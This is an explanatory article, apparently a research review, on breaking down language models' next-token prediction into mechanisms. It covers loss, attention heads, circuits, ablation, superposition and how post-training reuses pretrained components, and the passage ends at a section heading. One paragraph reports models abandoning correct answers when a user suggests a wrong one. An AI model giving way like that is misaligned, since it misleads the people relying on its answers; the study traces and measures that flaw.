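# Explaining next-token prediction in language models by breaking it into mechanisms

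## Next-token prediction, transformers and mechanistic explanation

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next piece. Developers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights (the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs) until the pieces that actually come next get high probability. This first stage, called pretraining, trains the model only to predict the next piece. Later training turns it into an assistant that answers questions or writes code.

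Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a trained network computes by studying its weights and intermediate values. Researchers who apply it to next-token prediction aim to split that ability into smaller ones, such as recalling that "Obama" often follows "Barack" or repeating a name from earlier in the text, and to find the parts of the network that carry out each one. To do this, they need a measure of how good the predictions are and a basic understanding of the network's parts.

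### Tokens and loss

The pieces of text are tokens, which can be words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or runs of spaces. A tokenizer fixes the list of tokens, called the vocabulary, before training begins. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Pythia, a family of open models that many interpretability researchers study, has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens. Its tokenizer comes from an earlier model. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) describes how the developers built it from the Pile, a mixed collection of text and code, with separate tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces.

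A token usually includes the space before a word, so the same word can be tokenized differently when no space precedes it. In the small models that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyzes, "Ralph" is a single token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. The model then has to predict "alph" after "R", though no human reader would think of this as a prediction.

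The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, begin from this chain rule. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per token. The loss is the average of those terms with the sign reversed:

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token that came next)

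The loss is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. A lower loss is better, and a model that always assigned probability 1 to the right token would have a loss of zero.

| Probability of the right token | Loss on that token (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 1/50,277 (uniform guess) | 10.83 |

Training starts from roughly a uniform guess. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) derives that a freshly initialised model gives each token the uniform probability times a random factor whose mean is one, and that the probabilities are exactly uniform if the developers set the output weights to zero. Training then removes most of the initial loss. For GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, report losses on a collection of web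 pages that run from 3.10 for the smallest model to 2.56 for the largest. The first three rows of the table average 2.53, so the largest model's loss is about what a model would have if it met those three cases equally often.

Losses on different texts do not compare directly. The smallest GPT-2 model scores 3.10 on the web pages and 2.85 on the Pile.

Some authors prefer perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats the two as equivalent. A loss of 2.56 is a perplexity of about 13, the uncertainty of choosing at random among 13 equally likely tokens. Small differences in loss can matter a good deal. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's published figures for its own models on a fixed set of its own code. They found that log-perplexity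 fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the measure does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. We can follow the prompt "Rome is in" through GPT-2 Small, the smallest GPT-2 model, assuming the tokenizer splits the prompt into three tokens.

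GPT-2 first uses a lookup table, the embedding, to turn each token into a vector of 768 numbers, then adds another vector for the token's position. The prompt is now three vectors. Each position keeps one running vector, called the residual stream, and every later part of the network takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. The stream itself does no processing, and Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel between layers.

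The model makes its prediction at the last position, where the stream so far holds only the word "in". The fact that the text concerns Rome sits two positions back. Attention heads are the parts that carry information between positions, and GPT-2 Small has twelve of them in each of its twelve layers. Two separate calculations govern a head. One settles where it looks. For the current position i and each position j up to and including i, the head computes a score from the two stream vectors,

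score(i, j) = xᵢ · QK · xⱼ / √d

where QK is a matrix of learned weights and d is the size of the small space in which the head compares them. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, turns the scores into weights aᵢⱼ that add up to one. The other calculation settles what the head copies. It multiplies each earlier vector by a second learned matrix, OV, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights:

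output at i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (xⱼ · OV)

So a head at "in" could put most of its weight on "Rome" and add a vector to the stream that amounts to "the subject is Rome". Elhage and colleagues stress that the two calculations can be cleanly separated. If a researcher records the weights aᵢⱼ and then holds them fixed, the head's output is a linear function of its input.

After each attention layer comes an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called a feedforward network. It processes each position separately and consists of neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 Small. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream and passes it through a non-linear function that returns little unless the sum is large. It then multiplies a fixed output vector by the result and adds it to the stream. Ferrando and colleagues relate this to a memory lookup, in which the input weights detect a pattern and the output vector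 is the stored content. For example, a neuron that responds to "Rome" together with a phrase about location might add a vector that favours "Italy".

The last component is the unembedding matrix, which has one column per token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the final stream vector by a token's column gives that token's logit, an unnormalised score, and a softmax over all the logits gives the probabilities. In a real model, many heads and neurons share the work done in this sketch by one head and one neuron. Some recent models also differ from the textbook design. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 replace three of every four full attention layers with linear attention layers, which need less compute.

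### The logits as a sum

Because every part only adds to the stream, the final stream vector at the last position is a plain sum, and the unembedding, being linear, applies to each term separately:

logits = embedding · U + Σ (head outputs · U) + Σ (MLP outputs · U)

Here U is the unembedding matrix. For GPT-2 Small the sum has 157 terms: the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. Each term is a list of logits, one per token, so a researcher can see how much a given head added to the logits for "Italy" and "France". This is called direct logit attribution. Only differences between logits matter, because adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. If one token's logit is 2.3 higher than another's, that token is about ten times as probable.

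Before the unembedding, the model normalises the residual stream by dividing it by its own standard deviation, which depends on every part of the stream at once. Direct logit attribution handles this by keeping the divisor from the full run. To measure the resulting error, Baroni and colleagues took every attention head in GPT-2 Small and, on 1,000 sequences of text, compared the attribution with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output and normalised again. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average size of the effect. They then fine-tuned the model to work with constants in place of the divisors. This removed the discrepancy, but loss on web text was about 0.07 nats higher than after ordinary fine-tuning of the same length. The sum of contributions is therefore exact for the altered model, but only a rough guide to the effects of individual heads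 in the original.

The other complication is that parts contribute additively to the logits but not to the loss, so how much a part reduces the loss depends on what the other parts contribute. Suppose a part adds 2 to the right token's logit. If the model would otherwise assign every token equal probability, the loss falls by almost exactly 2 nats. If the right token already had probability 0.9, the loss falls by 0.09 nats.

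The embedding term in the sum involves no other position, so it can depend only on the current token. A model consisting of that term alone could do no better than reproduce how often each token follows the current one in the training text. These frequencies are bigram statistics. In general, n-gram statistics give the frequency with which each token follows a given sequence of n−1 tokens, so a unigram frequency ignores the context, a bigram frequency uses one previous token and a trigram frequency uses two. Elhage and colleagues found that the embedding term in larger models does not hold the full bigram table, because other parts of the model already predict some of it. The term tends to fill in pairs that no general grammatical rule covers, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

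### Circuits and ablation

A logit attribution measures only what a part adds directly to the output, but much of a part's effect passes through later parts. The MLP neuron above, for example, depends on the head to bring "Rome" to its position. To trace these indirect effects, researchers treat the network as a graph in which the nodes are heads and MLP layers, and an edge runs from one node to a later node that takes in its output. A circuit is a portion of this graph that carries out one behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a working definition that many would accept, in which a circuit is a small set of components and connections that by itself does most of what the full model does on the chosen task.

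Researchers test whether a part belongs to a mechanism by ablation, which means removing or replacing the part's output and measuring how the predictions change. The replacement can be zero, the part's average output over many texts, or its output on another text. Ferrando and colleagues give an example of the last option, in which replacing an MLP layer's output on "Rome is in" with the same layer's output on "Paris is in" changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France". This shows that the layer's output carries some information about the city. Ablation tests whether a part is necessary, and the reverse experiment tests whether it is sufficient by running the model on a corrupted prompt and restoring only that part's normal output.

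The choice of replacement affects the result. Replacing a component's output with zeros can put the network into states that no real text produces, and the resulting damage elsewhere can be mistaken for evidence about the missing component. The opposite error can also occur, because later components sometimes compensate for a missing one and make it look unimportant when it isn't.

### Why one part has several roles

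Most neurons and attention heads do more than one job. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) inspected by eye the ten output patterns most closely associated with each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small. They estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. Researchers call neurons and heads like these polysemantic.

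The leading explanation is that a model has too few dimensions to give each feature its own. Each MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by the middle of a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons have added to the stream as it has dimensions. However, most of what a model could usefully represent is absent from any given text. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, and they interfere only on the rare occasions when two of them occur together. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, caution that it remains unclear whether the hypothesis is fundamentally right or merely useful. They are more confident about its practical implication, that neurons, heads and layers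 are not the natural units of a network.

### Dividing the task and dividing the model

We can picture a table with a row for every prediction the model makes and a column for every part of the model. Each cell contains the amount that part added to the correct token's logit in that prediction. Dividing the task means grouping the rows by kind of prediction, and dividing the model means grouping the columns or splitting them into finer ones.

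Either can proceed without the other. N-gram statistics give a division of the task that needs no model at all, since the log-probability of a token splits exactly by how much context it uses:

ln p(c | a, b) = ln p(c) + [ln p(c | b) − ln p(c)] + [ln p(c | a, b) − ln p(c | b)]

Suppose "Obama" makes up one token in 50,000, but has probability 0.9 after "Barack" and 0.95 after "President Barack". Knowing the previous token then raises its log-probability by 10.7 nats, and knowing the one before that adds another 0.05. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) computes quantities of this kind over Pythia's tokens and tests how well a linear readout recovers them from the model's activations. A successful readout would show that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it or which parts of the model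 put it there.

A mechanistic decomposition claims that an identifiable piece of the model produces each kind of prediction, but a task may not single out one such piece. Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for the circuits behind literal copying, in which a model sees A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must continue with D. The usual explanation for this ability is induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. The team ran an automated circuit search on five Pythia models, using tokens from four frequency bands plus a mixed control, three times each, and got 75 circuits. The circuits differed in structure, even between repeated runs on the same band. Yet a circuit from one band generally worked on the others, and in every model but the smallest, a core common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.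 The same procedure did detect the difference in small transformers that used different components for two rules. So one kind of prediction can have many equally good circuits, and finding one of them does not establish that it is *the* mechanism.

A model's parts also need not match the categories we would use to sort its predictions by meaning. In a one-layer transformer, Elhage and colleagues found heads that raise the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK and OV matrices of a single head cannot store the two phrases separately, so such a head also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Two of these phrases are idioms and two are mistakes, but one pattern in the head's weights covers all four.

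A double dissociation would count as a match: removing one piece damages one ability and spares another, and removing a second piece does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) borrow this standard from neuroscience in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They also show that the measured separation depends heavily on the choice of units. They scored the separation between two unrelated tasks in recurrent networks (an older design) trained on a set of simple cognitive tasks. With whole neurons as the units, one type of network scored 0.00. When the units could be directions that cut across neurons, the same network scored 0.37 to 0.47. For language models, they report a similar separation between syntax and meaning, but on the weaker evidence of which sentences lie close together in each subspace. A researcher who tests only neurons or heads may therefore conclude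 that two abilities are inseparable when different units would separate them. This is one motive for parameter decomposition, which uses simple components of the weights themselves as units.

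## Why take next-token prediction as the behaviour to explain

Most circuit studies start from a task a person picked, such as adding two numbers or completing a sentence with the right name. A researcher could instead try to explain next-token prediction as a whole.

### The case for the whole task

During pretraining, almost the only signal that adjusts a weight is the gradient of the next-token prediction loss, the rate at which the loss rises or falls as each weight changes. Each training step moves the weights against the gradient, which tends to lower the loss. A mechanism is therefore in the finished model because it improved some predictions, or because it came along with something that did. Tracking names and doing sums are descriptions people applied to GPT-2 after training, and neither was a training objective in itself.

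The task also applies to any text. Researchers don't have to write prompts or decide which answers count as correct, because the text supplies the right token at each position. A sample of ordinary text covers the model's behaviours in the proportions in which they occur, including abilities that nobody thought to look for and cases where the model fails. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate a circuit on inputs the model gets wrong as well as those it gets right, since an account of how a model succeeds may not explain why it fails.

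The loss measures the model's overall performance in a single number, so researchers can use it to track how much they have explained. A uniform guess over GPT-2's vocabulary has a loss of about 10.8 nats per token, and GPT-2 Small scores 3.10 on web text, which leaves about 7.7 nats to explain. If a simplified model built from known mechanisms reached 5 nats, the researcher would know that 1.9 nats were still unexplained, even without knowing which mechanisms were missing. This gap between the simplified model and the real one is well defined even though, as the previous section showed, the contributions of separate parts do not simply add up. A collection of circuits for ten hand-picked tasks provides no such measure, so a researcher cannot tell from it whether the circuits cover most of what the model does or hardly any of it.

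### A hand-picked task: indirect object identification

The best-known circuit in a language model illustrates the alternative. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. Across 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

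To find the heads responsible, the team worked backwards from the output. They ran the model on a normal prompt but, along one route through the network, replaced a head's output with its output on a prompt with three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, that route mattered. They then looked for heads that fed into the ones they had found, and so on back to the input. The resulting circuit has 26 heads. At the second "John", some detect that the name has occurred before. Others bring this information to the end of the prompt, where it turns attention away from "John". A last group attends to the remaining name, "Mary", and copies it to the output.

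When the team replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output, 87% of the logit difference survived. They found gaps with a harder test, in which they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and searched for removals that would make the two behave differently. In the worst cases, the two differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect. This is partly because the model has redundant heads. When the team removed all the main copying heads from the model, other heads took over, and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

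This is a detailed account of a real behaviour, but it covers only a small part of what the model does on these prompts. The score compares "Mary" only with "John", so anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out. "Mary" gets an average probability of 0.49, and a logit difference of 3.56 makes it about 35 times as likely as "John", so the two names together hold about half the probability. If the model had split that half evenly, each name would have had about 0.25, and the loss would have been about 1.4 nats instead of 0.7. Choosing between the names therefore lowers the loss by about 0.7 nats. The rest of the improvement over a uniform guess, about 9.4 nats, comes from such things as predicting that a recipient should come next and that people already mentioned are likely candidates. The study held most of this fixed, and its averages preserved the grammar of each template.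 It also did not explain the MLP layers, although removing all of them after the first made the task impossible.

The task covers even less of ordinary text. The example sentence has 15 tokens, including its ending, and the task is to predict only one of them. Ordinary prose also rarely has two names, one of them repeated, followed by a verb of giving. The original prompts form a finite set. For the blog post *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ronakrm ran GPT-2 Small on all of the roughly 9 million strings that one family of the templates could produce, and found that the model fails for some names, including "Lisa".

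*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) lists several reasons to study this task: the answer is a single token, success is easy to score, the prompts vary along controlled dimensions, and earlier findings are available for comparison. Wang and colleagues compare their example to a model organism in biology, which scientists study closely in the hope that what they find holds elsewhere. A broader, shallower study could easily have missed the backup heads.

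Some of the circuit, however, makes sense only in terms of the training objective. Two heads consistently lower the logit of the right name, which is a defect if the goal is for the model to say "Mary". The team speculates that these heads help the model hedge, since confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the loss on that token rises by 4.6 nats, far more than the model would gain by becoming slightly surer of its correct answers.

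A narrow task also doesn't guarantee a single mechanism. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made variants of four standard tasks, for example by adding a third person to the sentence or putting it in the passive. They searched for a circuit on each variant and tested it on the others. Across three models, circuits transferred in both directions in only 43 of 136 pairs of variants, and in 3 of 21 for indirect object identification. Most of the other pairs transferred in one direction, which could mean that one mechanism includes the other. Only 7 pairs failed in both directions, so the evidence for entirely separate mechanisms is weaker than the 43 of 136 figure suggests. Still, choosing a small task is not enough to isolate a natural unit of the model.

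### No algorithm to look for

One advantage of a hand-picked task is that someone can write down how a model might do it. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) distinguish two ways of explaining a model. A researcher can propose an algorithm and check whether the model's parts correspond to its steps, or find the parts that matter and then work out what they do. They argue that both approaches are difficult for next-token prediction, because nobody can easily write down a full algorithm for continuing arbitrary text, and a search for the important parts may return the entire model.

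The second problem is nearly unavoidable, because over a large enough sample of text, nearly every head and MLP layer will improve some prediction. A version of it occurs even with narrow tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components largely share the same components across tasks, so they reveal little about how the model solves any one task. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific, in that removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task far more than removing another task's circuit did.

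A circuit search on mixed data can also return a high-scoring circuit that combines separate mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition prompts with prompts that ask which object is in which box, the search on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct returned a single circuit that preserved 92% of the model's performance on addition and 70% on the boxes. The circuit for addition alone scored −17% on the boxes, and the circuit for the boxes alone scored 12% on addition. The joint circuit had combined parts of two mechanisms, which could not be seen from its score. Next-token prediction also mixes different tasks, but on a much larger scale.

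The best reply is that a small subgraph was never the right goal for the whole task. All parts of the model matter for next-token prediction, so it is more informative to ask which parts matter for which predictions. Sun and Toneva themselves take a step in this direction by sorting next tokens into groups and testing which groups GPT-2 handles much as it handles a simpler grammatical task. Researchers also don't need a complete algorithm in advance. They can propose one for a group of predictions, such as those that repeat an earlier phrase, and use the loss to check how much it accounts for. The drawback is that the whole task has no ready-made division, so researchers have to justify the one they choose.

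### Features with no immediate use

A model's internal state at each position contains much more than what helps to predict the next token, even when training rewards only next-token prediction. Models trained on the moves of a board game, for instance, represent parts of the board that have no bearing on the next legal move. This looks like a problem for explaining a model through its objective.

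Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain it by asking where the training signal for such features comes from. They call a feature useless for the next token if some optimal predictor of that token could do without it. They then pick one vector in the residual stream, at a given layer and position i, and split the gradient of the total loss by whether it passes through that vector. Let Lⱼ be the loss on the prediction made at position j, and let a star mark a gradient computed with the chosen vector treated as a constant, so that no signal passes through it. Then

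direct = ∇Lᵢ − ∇Lᵢ*

pre-cached = Σ (∇Lⱼ − ∇Lⱼ*), over all j other than i

shared = Σ ∇Lⱼ*, over all j

The starred terms cancel, so the three parts add up exactly to the full gradient. The direct part favours information in the vector that helps predict the next token. The pre-cached part favours information that later positions will pick up through attention. For example, in "Rome is in", the vector at "Rome" is useful at "in", two tokens later. The shared part affects the vector without involving it, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. A feature useful at one position can therefore also appear at positions where it isn't useful.

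The team could switch off two of these influences. They removed pre-caching with myopic training, which blocks the gradient from each prediction to earlier positions, and removed sharing by using different weights for the early and late parts of a sequence. In a toy task that required an induction-like mechanism, models trained myopically never learned the solution. The mechanism needs one layer to record which token came before, and myopic training blocks the gradient that would teach the layer to do this.

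They next trained a small transformer, known as an OthelloGPT, on random games of Othello, in which two players take turns placing tiles on an 8×8 board. Each token names the square just played, and the legal next moves depend on the state of the board. A square counts as useless for the next token if switching the owner of its tile would not change the set of legal moves. The team trained the model once, located the directions that represent each square, and then repeated the same training run while measuring how far each part of the gradient moved the model towards those representations. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, and positive numbers mean the gradient helped build the feature.

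| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, but the other two are positive. The model does represent these squares, though less accurately than those that do affect the next move. This fits earlier findings that OthelloGPT's representation of the board is unreliable where different boards allow the same moves. The result comes from a single training run.

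For language, the team trained four-layer models on simple children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, so 0.76 nats per token depended on information computed at earlier positions for use at later ones. Myopic training barely harmed grammatical features such as parts of speech. The clearest pre-cached feature was a token's position in the story.

Retraining a large model would have cost too much, so the researchers used an approximation for Gemma 2 2B, a pretrained model from Google. They took features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few directions from a long list. They removed each feature in turn and divided the effect on later predictions by the effect on the next one. Features with very high or very low ratios were more often about code or the formal structure of text. Features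 with high ratios contributed less than those with low ratios to simple readouts that predict tokens further ahead, the opposite of what one might expect. The ratio describes only the finished model, so it cannot show which signal created a feature early in training.

These results answer most of the objection. A pre-cached feature helps predict a later token rather than the next one, and the loss covers both predictions. The behaviour to explain is therefore prediction over a whole text, and an account that covers only the next token will miss part of how the model does it. Shared features are a harder case because they can appear where they improve no prediction, so even a perfect explanation of the loss could leave out things the model represents.

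*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that most methods for finding circuits explain one particular token, and that it remains difficult to summarise the computations behind behaviour that unfolds over a longer output. Many correct explanations of single tokens may not tell a reader that the model was working towards a particular conclusion, even though the chain rule means that the probabilities of single tokens in principle determine the probability of any passage.

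### What later training changes

Few people use a model straight out of pretraining. Developers continue with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example responses, and usually with reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that are correct or that people prefer. If this further training replaced the model's mechanisms, a decomposition of the pretrained model would not explain the models most people use.

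Further training should leave much of a pretrained model intact, because the standard method, as described in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), starts from that model and penalises departures from it. Direct comparisons support this, at least for factual knowledge. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced where models hold the information that decides whether a statement such as "The city of Seattle is in France" is true. In Llama-3.1-8B, the maps of these locations before and after further training had correlations of about 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets, though the team first set the weaker effects to zero, which may have raised the correlations. Internal vectors from the pretrained model almost always worked when inserted into the later model. The reverse often failed, which suggests that further training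 had added new representations alongside the old ones. The direction that separates true from false statements also stayed much the same, but the direction that governs refusal of harmful requests changed more.

Some behaviour that people attribute to later training depends on components formed in pretraining. Models often switch from a correct answer to a wrong one when the user suggests it. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found eight attention heads in each of three models for which resetting the heads undid 69% to 92% of such switches in multiple-choice questions. Copying the pretrained model's query and output weights for these heads into the finished model barely changed its behaviour, so later training had not created the switching in those weights. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a suggested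 answer, was enough to produce the switching in chat format. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the effect in 12 of 13 comparisons. The same heads played only a modest role when models answered in free text.

Reasoning is the more important test, because it is where later training improves models most. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model two ways of solving arithmetic puzzles, one working forwards and one backwards, each suited to a different kind of puzzle. A model that had learned both at first chose between them at random. Through reinforcement learning, it learned to match the method to the puzzle, and its accuracy rose to at least 95% on harder puzzles. Models that had learned only one method levelled off at 50% to 60%. None of them developed a new method, though the puzzles were artificial and left little room for one.

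Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to turn pretrained models into reasoning models without retraining them. Where a pretrained model and a reasoning model predicted different next tokens, they added a vector to the pretrained model's internal state to prompt a particular kind of step, such as checking a result. They used the reasoning model to select the kind of step. This closed about 76% of the gap between the two models' performance on mathematics problems when the reasoning model had been trained purely by reinforcement learning, but only 11% when it had been trained to imitate another model's reasoning. The team concludes that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, whereas imitation installs new ones. The 11% figure could also mean that a single vector is too crude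 to activate a mechanism the pretrained model already has.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) gives an example of reuse. A direction computed from the pretrained model's activations makes the reasoning model go back and reconsider its steps, but doesn't have this effect on the pretrained model. The pretrained model already had the representation, and finetuning connected it to a new behaviour.

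Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, offer the strongest evidence for new mechanisms. They compared circuits before and after training and found that imitation brought many additional attention heads into use, while reinforcement learning made fewer and more targeted changes. About two-thirds of the original heads stayed active after imitation. To test whether the new heads matter, they disabled them, with mixed results. In a small model, this lowered the score on one mathematics exam from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. In a larger model, it raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. In another experiment, disabling about ten heads that had emerged during fine-tuning brought scores close to zero.

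A decomposition of a pretrained model should therefore largely carry over to an assistant built from it, though this is more certain for stored facts and for reinforcement learning than for training by imitation. Many models get both kinds of training, and the one such model that Venhoff and colleagues tested recovered only about 20% of the gap. All these studies also used open models of 70 billion parameters or fewer. Even where the mechanisms survive, the conditions that activate them may change, so anyone who applies the decomposition to an assistant has to check again when each mechanism operates. Ordinary text also no longer defines the right answer, but an explanation can instead be judged by how closely it reproduces the probabilities the assistant assigns to each next token.

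### What an average hides

The loss gives every token in a text equal weight, so frequent kinds of prediction dominate it. If one mechanism reduces the loss by 0.7 nats on one token in 100,000, and another reduces it by 0.01 nats on one token in ten, the second lowers the average loss about 140 times as much, although the first may be much more interesting. A researcher who ranks mechanisms by their effect on the loss will therefore spend a long time on those that predict common tokens, such as commas and articles.

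A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.0001 adds 9.2 nats to the total loss, about as much as 13 tokens with a probability of one half. Names, numbers and unusual words therefore count for more in the average loss than their frequency suggests, and more than they would in a count of correct predictions.

A smoothly falling curve of average loss also hides what the model is learning at any given time. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues measured what share of the loss gradient falls along the directions that encode each of 12 concepts, such as parts of speech or types of named entity, and corrected it for the share a control task would give. For 11 of the 12 concepts in one model and 9 in another, the share peaked before the concept became much easier to read from the model's activations. Some concepts had several peaks, far apart in training.

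Both problems come from the averaging, and researchers can correct for it by reporting the loss separately for code, names or repeated phrases, or by giving rare tokens more weight. Neither changes what they set out to explain. Frequency still matters for understanding how the model developed, because training also weighted tokens by how often they occur. But it is a poor guide to what people most need to know. Reweighting helps with rare but important behaviours only if the sample of text includes examples of them.

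## Dividing predictions into kinds

Explaining all of next-token prediction requires choosing how to divide predictions into kinds, because text has no built-in division. Researchers have grouped predictions by how much context they need, how well a few simple statistics reproduce them, which of the model's weights they depend on, and how closely the model's computation resembles the one it uses for a simpler task. These criteria produce different groups.

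### By amount of context

Suppose we reveal the context one token at a time, starting with the token just before the one we want to predict and working backwards. Each token we reveal changes the probability of the right answer. Let xₜ be the token to predict, and let gainₖ be the change in its log-probability when we reveal the token k places back:

gainₖ = ln p(xₜ | xₜ₋ₖ, …, xₜ₋₁) − ln p(xₜ | xₜ₋ₖ₊₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

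If we add up the gains for all the earlier tokens, each intermediate log-probability appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains is

ln p(xₜ | all earlier tokens) = ln p(xₜ) + gain₁ + gain₂ + … + gainₜ₋₁

The "President Barack Obama" example used the first two gains. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues derive the general version and show that each gain is a pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of how strongly two particular events go together. Let y be the newly revealed token and c the tokens between y and xₜ. Because p(xₜ, y | c) = p(xₜ | y, c) p(y | c),

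gain = ln p(xₜ | y, c) − ln p(xₜ | c) = ln [ p(xₜ, y | c) / ( p(xₜ | c) p(y | c) ) ]

The gain is zero if y and xₜ are independent given the tokens between them. It is positive if they occur together more often than they would if independent, and negative if less often.

Take the sentence "She loves jazz, so she moved to New Orleans", with invented probabilities for the last word.

| Context revealed | Probability of "Orleans" | Log-probability | Gain (nats) |
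|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.00001 | −11.51 | |
| "New" | 0.02 | −3.91 | 7.60 |
| "to New" | 0.04 | −3.22 | 0.69 |
| "moved to New" | 0.03 | −3.51 | −0.29 |
| everything before | 0.24 | −1.43 | 2.08 |

The context raises the log-probability by 10.08 nats in total, and the word "New" accounts for three quarters of that. "Moved" lowers it slightly, perhaps because more people move to New York. The last row is the sum of several gains, most of which presumably come from "jazz". A researcher could therefore look for two mechanisms, one that stores which words follow "New" and one that carries the topic of the sentence forward.

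The identity is exact, but each token's credit depends on the order in which we reveal the tokens. If we had revealed "jazz" first, it would have received some of the credit that now goes to "New". Starting with the nearest token makes the terms match n-gram statistics, but a transformer has no built-in order like this, since an attention head can attend directly to any earlier position. Counting also fails quickly as the context grows. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs and 125 trillion triples, so most long contexts never occur twice, and their counts are no use for predicting the next token. A cruder division by context sorts tokens by their position in the text, and researchers use it mainly to study in-context learning.

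Wang, Mallinar and colleagues trained linear probes to test whether models represent the separate terms. A linear probe estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of the values in the residual stream. They computed n-gram statistics from a collection of Wikipedia articles and tested the probes on n-grams the probes had not been trained on. The table gives R², the share of the variation in each quantity that the best layer's probe accounted for in the fully trained models.

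| Quantity | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram log-probability | 0.890 | 0.886 |
| Bigram log-probability | 0.835 | 0.824 |
| Gain from the previous token | 0.644 | 0.625 |
| Trigram log-probability | 0.758 | 0.764 |
| Gain from the token before that | 0.157 | 0.179 |

A linear probe can barely recover the part of the trigram log-probability that the unigram and bigram terms don't already provide. It scores well on the full trigram log-probability, but it can do so by capturing those two terms. The weak result may reflect the method as much as the model, because a linear probe misses information stored in other forms, and the team used unsmoothed counts, which are noisy for n-grams that occur only a few times.

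The probes also read the model's activations at the position of the token whose probability they estimate, when the model has already processed that token. A probe one position earlier could hardly estimate the token's frequency with an R² of 0.89, because the model would not have processed it yet. The results therefore concern what a model encodes about the token it has just processed, and bear only indirectly on how it predicts the next one.

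The team also compared the models' actual predictions with unigram frequencies over the course of training. The predictions were closest to those frequencies at step 256 in the smaller model and step 128 in the larger one, out of 143,000 steps, and then moved away from them. But the probes could still recover unigram frequency long afterwards.

### By simple predictors

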